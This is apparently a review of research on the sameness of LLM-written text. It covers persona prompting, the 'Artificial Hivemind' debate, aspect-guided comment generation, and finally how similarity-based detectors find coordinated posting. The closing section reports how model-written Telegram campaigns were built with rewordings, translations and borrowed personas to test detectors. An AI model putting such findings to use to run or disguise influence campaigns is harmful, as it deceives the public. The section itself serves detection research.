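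*Complexity* estimates how many independent ways similar personas can differ. If all the personas lay on a line from shy to outgoing, their complexity would be about 1. Coverage can be high even when personas vary in only one way. In an illustration in the paper, a single winding line passes through 89% of the human spheres.

| Source of answers | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
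| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

People score exactly 1.00 for coverage because the spheres surround those same people, and a new sample would score lower. Even so, no model came close to people on all three measures. Seven of the eight produced tighter clusters than people did, with about a third to a half of the human complexity. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, was built for role-play, and its answers were more complex than people's but reached only 6% of the human spheres, so most of its variety was of a kind people rarely show. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely narrowed the gap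 for any model.

Some of the clustering may come from the invented profiles. Each profile rated the persona low, neutral or high on five personality traits, and the questionnaire measures the same traits. A model that followed those ratings would produce clusters, whereas nobody had assigned the real participants to one of three levels. Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received profiles of the 2,058 real participants, so the invented profiles are probably not the only cause, although the only evidence for this is a two-dimensional map.

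The results varied widely between tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B used the equivalent of only 1.4 of the five ratings on the questionnaire but 4.3 on the moral dilemmas, the most of any model. Qwen3-4B used 3.0 on the questionnaire and 1.2 on the dilemmas. A persona's political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the moral ratings. This may be partly because the instructions told the model to judge each dilemma as an impartial observer.

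Variety in questionnaire answers may not reflect variety in prose, because two personas that both choose 3 might give quite different reasons, and two that choose 1 and 5 might use the same phrases. The study also has no condition without personas, so it can't show whether the profiles made any model's answers more or less varied.

### What the self-introductions add

The self-introductions are closer to the posts and essays in other studies. Averaged over the models, 89% of the introductions indicated the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% indicated age and 23% social class. The counts come from keyword lists, which miss indirect clues such as a neighbourhood or a job. Still, if a model leaves out the same attributes every time, many different profiles will lead to similar texts.

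Each persona wrote three introductions, so the researchers could separate variation within a persona from differences between personas. They measured seven features of style, including length, vocabulary and the use of emotional words. In seven of the eight models, most of the variation was among introductions by the same persona. The share ranged from about half in Qwen3-4B to 83% in MiniMax-M2-Her. Repeating one persona therefore didn't make these features uniform, although the content could still have been much the same.

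Xiao and colleagues regard a very high share as a failure, because a simulated person should sound like the same person each time. It could be an advantage for someone who wants varied text. Qwen3-4B was the most consistent model, partly because it relied on a template. With names and numbers masked, 13.6% of its introductions opened with the same sentence.

### Faithful personas and human-like spread

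In Liu and colleagues' study, the models that followed instructions most closely wrote the least varied statements. Results from the personality questionnaire show a related trade-off. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the trait level in a profile and the persona's questionnaire score. They also measured the gap between "high" and "low" personas in standard deviations.

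The five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had gaps of 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so two groups can differ by at most 4 points. A gap of 13.7 standard deviations is therefore possible only if scores within each group have a standard deviation below 0.3 points, which means that members of the same group had almost the same scores.

Xiao and colleagues contrast these gaps with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups such as men and women, but those groups weren't selected for personality. A fairer comparison would sort people by the trait itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 standard deviations. By that standard, the most faithful models still exaggerated, but only by a factor of two or three. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B, with gaps of 4.2 and 4.1, didn't exaggerate.

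Models with lower fidelity don't necessarily have a human-like spread. MiniMax-M2-Her had a fidelity of only 0.41 and a gap of 1.1, but its coverage was the lowest of all. CoSER-Llama-8B had a more natural gap than most, but 83.7% of its answers were a 3.

Models trained to play characters had lower coverage on the questionnaire than the models they were based on. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further on dialogue from literature, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original. Its fidelity was also lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.92. In a sequence based on Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar character training, and to 0.38 in HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning. The middle model is the researchers' own approximation of a stage in HER-32B's development.

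The paper concludes that persona training narrows the population. Character training clearly narrowed the ratings, but it did not clearly narrow the prose of the self-introductions. Their complexity was higher in CoSER-Llama-8B than in the original Llama (21.4 against 16.6), and higher in HER-32B than in Qwen3-32B (25.5 against 20.8). The character-trained models also opened their introductions in a wider variety of ways. However, about a fifth of CoSER-Llama-8B's openings followed a single pattern, and CoSER-Qwen-32B wrote little more than one paragraph per introduction.

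Most of the models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the study included no leading commercial models. Larger models may combine the 26 attributes better, although Qwen3-32B had a wider gap between high and low personas than Qwen3-4B did.

### Exaggeration in simulated partisans

A persona can also consist of a real person's writing. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, whose vocabulary results appear in the previous section, simulated 1,186 X users who posted about the 2024 US election. Each model replied to the same posts as the person it was imitating.

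One version of the prompt gave only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. The other left out the number and supplied the username, profile text and 30 past posts. The history had a large effect on the bigger of two DeepSeek models:

| Simulated user | Type of reply | Leaning only | With post history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 45% | 95% |
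| Neutral | Neutral | 71% | 13% |

The replies became more consistent with a partisan user's side but much less faithful to neutral users. Even the 95% figure may be exaggerated, because the researchers classified users as Republican if their posts averaged above 0.25, counting a pro-Republican post as 1 and a neutral one as 0. A user could meet that threshold with mostly neutral posts.

The larger Gemini model, by contrast, often wrote partisan replies when given only the political leaning, and still wrote many neutral ones when given the past posts. The two prompts also differ in several ways, so the change in DeepSeek's replies can't be attributed to the past posts alone. Giving the leaning as a bare number may be a weak way to convey a political identity.

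The simulated users also overused the standard markers of political identity. About 4% of the human posts contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, whereas more than 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. When given post histories, DeepSeek used some campaign hashtags, including #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024, up to 10 to 15 times as often as people did. The rainbow emoji was almost 20 times as common. But a few other political hashtags were slightly less common than in the human posts.

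A trait is exaggerated when it is stronger or more frequent than in the people the model imitates, whereas sameness means that texts differ little from each other. The earlier formula for two stances, $2p(1-p)$, also gives the chance that two posts differ on a feature found in a share $p$ of them. When DeepSeek's Republican replies went from 45% to 95%, the chance that two of them differed in this respect fell from about 50% to 10%, so exaggeration and sameness increased together.

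Greatly exaggerating how often posts contain hashtags can instead make the set more varied on this feature. If 4% of posts contain a hashtag, two randomly chosen posts will differ in whether they have one about 8% of the time. If half of the posts contain one, that rises to 50%. The posts may still look alike if they always use the same few hashtags.

Caricature did not always come with low variety in the data, so a varied set of posts may still caricature the people it imitates. Adding the post history increased the use of political markers but also brought the variety of the vocabulary closer to the human level. In Liu and colleagues' study, personas with an opinion unusual for their group produced less exaggerated portrayals of that group, but slightly less varied statements.

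### The "Artificial Hivemind" and the poet

The strongest evidence that a persona can increase variety comes from a dispute about unconditioned output. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that individual models repeat themselves, in addition to the convergence between models discussed earlier. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the results formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Most answers remained similar under min-p sampling, a method intended to make output more diverse. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that lasting solutions would require changes to training.

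Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the metaphors for time are concentrated, but they found one dominant image and many rare ones rather than two clusters. In their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, with some responses using both. The original researchers also shared 2,150 responses from a different selection of 43 models, of which 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

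Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about training. Some of them had previously reanalysed the evidence for min-p and found no sign that it increases diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. The original paper hadn't tested different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including one that began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés."

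Their largest reported gain was in the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread out in. For a set of embeddings with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along its main directions, the ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If three directions have equal variance, the ratio is 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. The ratio measures the shape of the spread, not its size, so doubling every distance between texts would not change it.

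For all models pooled, the poet persona raised the ratio from 13.8 to 44.8, averaged over the 12 topics. Rao's quadratic entropy, which unlike the ratio depends on how far apart the metaphors are, rose by 30%, to 0.443.

The participation ratio also rose within single models, from 9.3 to 19.2 on average, so pooling alone doesn't explain the increase. Most persona studies lack this comparison between repeated use of one persona and the same model doing the same task without it. Length doesn't explain the increase either, since the poet's metaphors were shorter than the ordinary ones.

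Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the gains don't amount to a larger number of ideas. For each topic and prompt, they had a language model group 100 metaphors by idea, and they counted only ideas that appeared at least ten times. The equivalent number of equally common ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to 34% of the metaphors that fitted a counted idea.

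The share of metaphors that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to roughly 40%. Some of these may express new ideas too rare to reach the threshold of ten, and others may be odd variations with no clear idea. The count can't distinguish the two, so it doesn't show whether the number of ideas increased. The researchers also didn't check whether the metaphors were good, and they had no human metaphors for comparison.

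It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the role of poet. The poet prompt included instructions to use surprising imagery and avoid clichés, and a version with an instruction to write an original metaphor, but no mention of a poet, increased variety too. The poet prompt had the larger effect within models and in the pool, but no prompt consisted only of "You are a poet". Still, the result fits G. and Lindsey's finding that the default assistant is the most predictable character a model plays.

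## Experiments that vary the persona or aspect across prompts

Someone who needs a hundred posts about a wealth tax can send one prompt a hundred times, or write a hundred prompts that each describe a different person. Researchers who test the second approach usually report the variety of all the texts pooled together. Some gain is expected because a mixture is at least as varied as its parts are on average. The experiments measure how large the gain is and, in one case, how much of it remains within a single persona.

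Some of these experiments vary the model or the aspect instead of the persona. An aspect is a topic or manner of response, such as comparing a phone's specifications or joking about its price.

### Short and detailed personas

Developers use personas to make synthetic training data more varied, often taking them from PersonaHub, a very large collection of machine-written descriptions. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether this works in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. They had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts as each of 100 PersonaHub personas. They also shortened every persona to its first clause, so that a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". In other conditions, the prompt limited the answer to roughly the length of a human answer to the same task.

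They scored each condition by giving each of the 100 prompts a random persona, measuring the 100 answers as one set, and averaging over 100 reshuffles. The table shows compression ratios; a lower ratio means more variety. The human answers had a ratio of 2.51.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, length limit | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B, length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 2.57 |
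| Short persona | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.71 | 2.51 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.51 |

The length limit reduced Llama's compression ratio by 0.20, more than three times the effect of a persona, while the two effects were similar for DeepSeek. Extra detail in the persona made a small difference for DeepSeek and none for Llama. Some of the length effect probably arises only because compression ratios depend on text length, so the columns with a length limit give a fairer comparison between personas.

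Personas helped less consistently on other measures. DeepSeek, the larger model, improved on all four measures of wording and grammar. Llama improved only on the two based on compression, and with personas it repeated more long phrases across answers. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical variety only in larger models. Their one measure of similarity in meaning, based on embeddings, didn't improve for either model.

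These small gains don't rule out larger ones for answers to a single question. Each set covered 100 different tasks, so the answers differed a great deal even without personas. The task also seemed to limit what a persona could change. With longer prompts, DeepSeek's answers with short personas tended to be more similar to its answers with detailed ones (a rank correlation of 0.36).

Varied personas don't guarantee varied instructions. Kambhatla and colleagues examined two published sets of instructions that models had written on behalf of PersonaHub personas. Both sets were more repetitive than two sets written by people, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20 compared with 2.58 and 2.47.

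### Ten simulated concert viewers

Personas had a much more visible effect when the simulated people were all reacting to the same thing. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a live chat to accompany a four-minute video of the K-pop group LOONA. Every eight seconds, one call to Qwen2.5-32B could produce a message from each of ten simulated viewers. In the version with personas, each viewer had an age, gender, region, chat style and usually a favourite member of the group, while viewers in the other version had only first names. The prompts for both versions included the same sample fan messages.

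Eleven K-pop fans watched the video once with each version. Without personas, the simulated viewers often posted the same sample messages from the prompt. In one session, all ten simulated viewers posted the sample message "orbits assemble" (Orbits are LOONA's fans) at the same moment before the show. Similar bursts recurred throughout that session, and adding personas eliminated them.

The researchers report the differences as Cohen's $d_z$, the average difference between paired sessions divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

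| Measure | $d_z$ with personas |
|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | +5.63 |
| Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | −3.48 |
| Share of messages that repeat an earlier one exactly | −1.41 |
| Average message length | +2.65 |
| Gap between the most and least talkative viewer | +13.64 |

The first three results all mean more variety or less repetition. But $d_z$ measures how consistent a difference is as well as how large, so a value of 5.63 does not mean that variety rose fivefold. The sessions used the same video and prompts, so the difference between versions changed little between sessions, which makes $d_z$ large.

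The personas also changed how many messages each viewer posted. Without them, every viewer posted about 32, the maximum. With them, viewers' averages ranged from 9 to 32, and the total fell from about 318 messages per session to 243. A smaller collection tends to score higher on distinct-2, although longer messages tend to lower the score. More random sampling can't explain the improvement, because the temperature was 0.7 with personas and 1.2 without them. The researchers had raised it to 1.2 to counter the repetition.

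Human viewers rated the chat with personas as more natural than the one without (5.45 versus 4.00 out of 7). Their engagement and sense of connection were about the same in both versions, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a pilot with 11 people.

### Aspects and models in YouTube comments

A larger experiment separates the effect of varying the aspect from that of varying the model. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 35 models from nine providers to generate comments for nearly 7,600 YouTube videos about news, pop culture and technology. They compared the generated comments with human ones from 2018 and 2019, before AI-written comments were common. The paper puts the human collection at more than two million comments, but its breakdown by subject adds up to about 1.1 million.

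The researchers found each video's aspects by grouping the comments people had written on it, which gave an average of eight or nine per video. They grouped longer comments by meaning and shorter ones by features such as emotion, humour and sarcasm. GPT-5 then summarised each group. For the trailer of a film about a Bruce Springsteen fan, the aspects included excited reactions, personal memories of the music, and South Asian identity.

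There were four main conditions:

- One model wrote all the comments on a video from its title and a summary.
- Up to about 15 models shared the work, using the same prompt.
- One model wrote comments for every aspect, in proportion to the number of human comments in each group.
- Several models shared the work, each writing about one aspect.

A fifth condition used one model and varied only the sampling settings. The paper's main text describes it as a test of decoding, which is how the software picks tokens. Parts of the appendix attribute its results to "domain-focused prompting", but the prompt stayed the same throughout, according to the detailed procedure.

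That procedure also undermines the conclusion that extra randomness doesn't help. In the fifth condition, the temperature varied from 0.3 to 1.0, whereas the main conditions used about 1.0, and the other settings mostly excluded unlikely tokens. The output was therefore less random on average, and the condition didn't test temperatures above 1.

The researchers matched the length distribution of the generated comments to that of the human ones. These are the averages across all videos:

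| Source of comments | Mean distance in meaning | Type-token ratio | Self-repetition | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 2.13 |
| One model | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 2.74 |
| One model, less random sampling | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Several models | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 2.66 |
| One model, aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 2.43 |
| Several models, aspects | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 2.39 |

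One model's comments were 0.09 less varied in meaning than people's. Using several models narrowed that gap by about a third, varying the aspect across prompts narrowed it by more than half, and doing both narrowed it by two thirds. The remaining gap was smallest for pop culture (0.63, compared with 0.64 for people) and largest for news (0.60, compared with 0.65).

Varying the aspect again increased variety in wording more than using several models did. It closed about half of the gap in compression ratio, while using several models closed 13%. The type-token ratio nearly reached the human level, but phrases still recurred far more often than in human comments. Less random sampling made the wording more repetitive but left variety in meaning almost unchanged, which agrees with earlier evidence that temperature mostly affects wording.

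The ranking changed for variety in tone, which the researchers measured with classifiers for sentiment, humour, sarcasm and similar features. Without aspects, several models together scored 0.87, slightly above the human score of 0.86, and a single model scored 0.83. Adding aspects raised the single model's score to 0.85 but didn't raise the score for several models.

Two features of the design probably inflate the benefit of aspects. First, the aspects came from the same human comments that the output was judged against, so the model had already received a summary of what people said. This matters most for coverage, the share of human discussion themes that the generated comments reached. One model's coverage rose from 0.73 to 0.92 when it used aspects. Second, the prompt with aspects also told the model to vary stance, emotion and wording and to avoid near-duplicates. The other prompt gave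 weaker instructions, asking for diverse comments as if by different users.

As Tripto and colleagues added more comments per video, variety fell in every condition, including the human one, but it fell faster for the models. In small sets, the models' comments were sometimes as varied as people's or more so. Adding more models increased variety a lot at first and then much less. Models from the same provider resembled each other more than models from different providers did.

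### Choosing personas that are far apart

*Breaking Homogeneity* tests whether a carefully chosen set of five personas works better than a random one. The researchers converted a pool of 997 detailed profiles to embeddings and compared two ways of choosing five from it.

Coverage selection picks personas so that most of the pool lies close to at least one of them. Dispersion selection maximises the distance between the two closest members of the chosen set $S$:

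$$\max_{|S|=5} \; \min_{p \neq p' \in S} d(p, p')$$

Suppose a pool contains 95 office workers and five hermits with very different lives. Selecting for coverage would yield mainly office workers, while selecting for dispersion would yield several hermits. In the real pool, 90% of entries were within the distance defined as "close" to a member of the coverage set, compared with 0.5% for the dispersion set.

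The researchers also created new personas in two ways. One method sampled profiles to fill as many regions of the embedding space as possible. The other, called evolution, had a model repeatedly rewrite existing personas and kept the versions that lay further from the rest. The researchers then used dispersion selection to choose five personas from the enlarged pool.

In the first test, Gemma-4-31B listed unusual uses for seven everyday objects. Each condition produced 25 short answers per object, with five from each of five personas or, when no personas were used, five from each of five separate calls.

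| Personas | Mean cosine distance | Hull volume | Categories per valid use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 | 1.42 | 0.288 |
| Random | 0.202 | 1.54 | 0.331 |
| Dispersion selection | 0.202 | 1.96 | 0.357 |
| Evolution | 0.214 | 2.53 | 0.431 |

The paper's main result is that evolved personas increased diversity, measured by hull volume, by 78.8%. Hull volume is the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the answers' embeddings after they are reduced to five dimensions. Volume in five dimensions grows with the fifth power of width, so stretching the answers by 12% in every direction would produce the same increase. Mean cosine distance rose by 14% and was 6% higher than with random personas. Selecting personas from the existing pool gave no gain over random personas on that measure.

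Having people sort the answers into categories shows more clearly how many kinds of use the model suggested. By this measure, evolved personas increased the number of categories per valid use by half. On the three objects with human answers, however, the evolved personas scored 0.411 and the human answers scored 0.739. Cosine distance reverses that ranking, with 0.214 for the evolved personas and 0.149 for the human answers, so the average distance between phrases of a few words is evidently a poor guide to the number of ideas. Personas made of nonsense words had a higher cosine distance (0.233) than any of the meaningful sets in the table, even though only 69% of their answers were valid.

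The second test used five open-ended questions from the "Artificial Hivemind" project, with 50 answers to each. Personas made a larger difference in this test. Mean similarity was 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with random ones, 0.840 with dispersion selection and 0.798 with evolution. Wording changed even more, with the average overlap in three-word sequences falling from 0.247 without personas to 0.039 with random ones and 0.015 with evolved ones.

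Answer quality also fell. An automatic judge rated it 4.84 out of 5 without personas, 4.43 with random ones and 3.48 with evolved ones. The judge's scores agree only weakly with human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The paper's claim of "minimal trade-offs" is based instead on the first test, where usefulness ratings fell only from 4.30 to 4.08.

A third test asked for ten unrelated nouns. Personas barely raised the standard score for how unrelated the nouns in each list were, which was 89.1 without personas, 89.2 with random ones and 89.5 with evolved ones. But they made the lists differ more from each other, with the ten most common nouns making up about 45% of all nouns with either kind of persona, down from 53% without.

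Sets with more distant personas tended to produce more distant answers, but the relationship was loose. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation was 0.40 for object uses, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.55 for the open questions. The random condition used a single draw of five personas, and the published intervals reflect repeated runs with those five, so another random set might have done better or worse.

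### Planning before writing

Varying the plan across prompts can spread texts across different ideas, even without personas. The 2023 study that prompted GPT-4 for several opinions and the considerations behind them was an early attempt to draw out a range of reasons. The YouTube aspects do this more systematically, because each is a short outline for part of the collection.

Tripto and colleagues also tested aspects not drawn from human comments. They chose about 300 videos published after the models' training and gave GPT-5.2 each video's title, channel and summary. GPT-5.2 then proposed the aspects and decided how many comments to assign to each one. The gap between human and generated comments was similar to that in the main experiment. This suggests that a model can plan a varied discussion without seeing human comments, though the published comparison combines many measures into one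 score.

Springer and colleagues' tags act as keywords, and the benefit depended on drawing new tags for each story. In the persona-free conditions of *Breaking Homogeneity*, each call makes its own plan instead. For the five open questions, one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, another asked the model to step back and consider the general problem first, and a third combined the two.

| Prompt | Mean similarity in meaning | Overlap in three-word sequences |
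|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.946 | 0.247 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.949 | 0.096 |
| Stepping back first | 0.962 | 0.276 |
| Both combined | 0.929 | 0.055 |

Reasoning first often changed the wording, but the answers stayed nearly as similar in meaning as without it, and stepping back made them more similar. This is probably because separate calls produce much the same plan. Having a program draw the outline from a varied list avoids this problem, because the outline doesn't come from the model.

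The combined prompt also weakened the effect of personas. Mean similarity was 0.798 with evolved personas alone and 0.900 with both personas and planning. The paper presents the two techniques as complementary, which is true in the sense that adding personas improved on the combined prompt alone. But someone who already uses evolved personas would lose about 70% of the gain in variety by adding the planning instructions, while the quality rating would recover from 3.48 to 4.86.

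Planning personas for a particular task can also make them more suitable. For the object-uses task, *Breaking Homogeneity* tested an existing method that generates personas for each task. Answers from these personas covered 0.561 categories per valid use, compared with 0.431 for the general-purpose evolved personas, but the judge rated them less useful (3.59 against 4.08). Generating new personas for every task also takes more computation than reusing one set.

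### Variety within and between personas

None of these studies directly reports how much of its gain would survive if someone reused a single persona. *Breaking Homogeneity* does, however, publish two scores from which it is possible to estimate this for the five open questions. One is the mean distance between all answers, $\bar{d}$. The other is separation, the mean distance between answers from different personas minus the mean distance between answers from the same one. With ten answers from each of five personas, 1,000 of the 1,225 pairs combine different personas, so

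$$\bar{d}_{\text{within}} = \bar{d} - \frac{1000}{1225} \times \text{separation}$$

The table uses this formula, ignoring the few answers the researchers removed as invalid. "Typical" personas come from the most crowded parts of the pool.

| Personas | All answers | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | – | – |
| Typical | 0.126 | 0.058 | 0.141 |
| Random | 0.136 | 0.081 | 0.149 |
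| Dispersion selection | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| Evolution | 0.202 | 0.099 | 0.225 |

Differences between personas account for about 70% of the gain in variety from random or evolved personas. The rest comes from greater variety among answers from the same persona. Ten answers from one random persona were on average about 50% further apart than unconditioned answers to the same question, and ten from one evolved persona were about 80% further apart. Like the poet experiment, this is evidence that reusing one persona can increase variety. Typical personas produced almost no such increase, so the choice of persona matters even when only one is used.

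The evidence covers one model and five hand-picked questions. The answers may also differ partly because they repeat details from the long persona descriptions, which would increase the distances between them without adding ideas.

For the YouTube comments, most of the gain in variety from using several models comes from differences between the models' comments. If 15 models write equal shares, about 14 in every 15 pairs of comments come from different models. Two comments by different models therefore need to be only about 0.03 further apart than two by the same model to raise the distance from 0.56 for a single model to 0.59 for the pool. The gain from aspects is harder to separate into variety within and between aspects. Tripto and colleagues did not publish the variety within an aspect, and the stronger instructions to avoid duplicates could have increased it.

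In Kim and colleagues' concert chat, the clearest change was between viewers, who stopped posting the same message at the same time and began to differ in message length, style and posting frequency. The published results don't show whether any one viewer's messages became more varied. The creative-writing experiment also can't separate differences between personas from variation within one persona, because each scored set had only one answer per prompt and persona.

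## Detecting coordinated posts by their similarity

In coordinated posting, one actor directs many accounts and makes their posts look independent. If a model writes the posts and repeats the same few arguments, they may resemble each other more than posts by genuine supporters do. Platforms and researchers can look for this similarity, but honest people often post similar things too.

### Three separate questions

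Someone investigating a set of similar posts may want to know whether a machine wrote them, whether the accounts are coordinated, or whether the people behind them are deceiving readers. The answers can come in many combinations, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Machine-written? | Coordinated? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter asks a chatbot to tidy up her own post | Partly | No | No |
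| Members of a charity openly post a message it drafted for them | No | Yes | No |
| A man with one account invents a life story to support his argument | No | No | Yes |
| Paid staff run fake accounts and write every post by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| One operator fills fake accounts with a model's posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Similarity between accounts' posts is mainly evidence of coordination. It is weaker evidence of machine authorship, because people copy each other too, and it can't establish deception, because openly organised groups also repeat a message. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) similarly says that when algorithms detect accounts repeatedly sharing similar content at the same time, the pattern doesn't prove an intention to manipulate and rarely identifies who commissioned the posts.

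*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) studied campaigns that pose as grassroots movements. The people running the fake accounts usually have no personal commitment to the cause, and many put little effort into giving each account its own character, which is a reason to expect the accounts to look alike. Language models make it much easier to vary the accounts, so a pattern found in older campaigns may not hold for newer ones.

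### How a detector works

A typical detector based on similarity has six steps:

1. Collect posts on one topic from a limited period.
2. Convert each post to an embedding.
3. Score pairs of accounts by how many of their posts match.
4. Set a threshold by comparing the scores with those of genuine accounts.
5. Link the accounts above the threshold into groups.
6. Check timing, shared links, account histories and other evidence.

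*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested such a detector on the messaging platform Telegram. Because Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, the detector compares channels instead of personal accounts. Two posts match if they appeared within six hours of each other and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model covers many languages, so the detector can match a post with its translation.

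Busy channels will have many matches just because they post a lot about the same news. In early tests, raw counts ranked large news channels above the campaign channels. The detector therefore divides the number of matches between channels $i$ and $j$, written $c_{ij}$, by a measure of how much they post:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of original posts by channel $i$. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

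Suppose two news channels publish 400 posts each in a week and have 20 matches. Their tie is 20/400, or 0.05. If two campaign channels publish 98 posts each and have 28 matches, their tie is 28/98, or 0.29. A channel with five such ties scores 5 × 28/98, or 1.43. In real Telegram data for one week of July 2025, the median channel scored 0.14, and nine in ten scored below about 0.44.

A score of 1.43 can only be interpreted by comparing it with scores for genuine channels. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) set a baseline with a null model, which simulates what accounts would do if they acted independently. They studied the timing of shared actions, such as reposting the same message, rather than the wording of posts, but measures of similar wording also need a baseline.

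For each pair of accounts, they measured the average gap between the two accounts' actions on the same item. They then gave the actions random times and repeated this 100 times. If only a few of the random gaps are as short as the real one, the pair is unusually synchronised. The result depends on which habits the random version preserves:

- If it spreads actions evenly over the whole period, two people who both post late at night will look coordinated.
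- If it keeps each account's usual hours, those two people no longer stand out, but people who respond quickly to the same breaking story still do.
- If it keeps the burst of attention that each item received, a shared reaction to a viral post no longer counts as evidence.

Iannucci and colleagues applied four null models to 26 known information operations, and the choice of null model changed how detectable most types of coordination appeared.

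Linking accounts into groups adds another risk, because grouping algorithms return a dense cluster from any network, even a random one. Iannucci and colleagues found that, on the known operations, their methods returned significantly dense clusters even when those clusters didn't match the accounts in the operation. A dense cluster alone therefore doesn't establish that a campaign exists.

By one calculation, combining $M$ equally strong and independent signals of coordination lowers the minimum strength needed for detection by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, so four signals halve it. Real signals are seldom fully independent, since accounts that share the same link at the same moment often use similar words too.

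Combined scores can also mislead. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis combined semantic similarity with measures of vocabulary, repeated phrases and timing. One Russian-language channel had the most uniform content of any source in most of the periods studied, but the lowest combined score of any Telegram channel. They present this as a warning against relying on a single measure. However, the score was low partly because the channel posted in Russian. Russian word endings raise the measured variety of vocabulary, and a Russian channel shares almost no three-word sequences with English ones. The low score therefore isn't good evidence that the channel was independent.

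### Detection scores in TeleTwin

Researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts are coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels to data from up to 195 real Telegram channels that had covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They posted nothing on Telegram itself.

Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote the campaign posts. Each invented channel borrowed the description and style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most tests, it also posted the campaign's message four times a day. The messages were fictional, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid.

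The table shows AUC scores for campaigns of ten channels. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel ranks above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Where there are two figures, they come from campaigns with different posting times.

| How channels worded the message | Exact copies | Shared words and word pairs | Semantic similarity |
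|---|---|---|---|
| Same text in every channel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A separate rewording for each channel | 0.41 | 0.86–0.88 | 1.00 |
| Rewordings, half of the channels in Russian | 0.42–0.44 | 0.91–0.92 | 1.00 |
| Restated in each channel's borrowed voice | 0.41–0.46 | 0.91–0.93 | 1.00 |

Searching for exact copies failed as soon as the wording differed. Comparing shared words still helped, but less so for small campaigns and for vague messages without distinctive names. Semantic similarity separated the campaign channels from the genuine ones almost perfectly in every case shown.

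In *Lost in Transformation* (2023), Grimme, Pohl and colleagues concluded that simple similarity measures could no longer capture campaigns written by language models. In the results above, this was true of exact matching on Telegram and partly true of word matching, but embeddings could still capture a campaign that repeated its message often.

Giving each channel its own persona did not make the message harder to match by its words. For vague messages, word matching scored 0.92 when channels used personas and 0.74 when they used plain rewordings. This may be partly because 3–6% of the persona posts were exact duplicates, which the system used when a rewrite failed. A persona can also change the voice of a post without changing its claim or key terms, as in the persona-guided essays that kept using the same supporting arguments.

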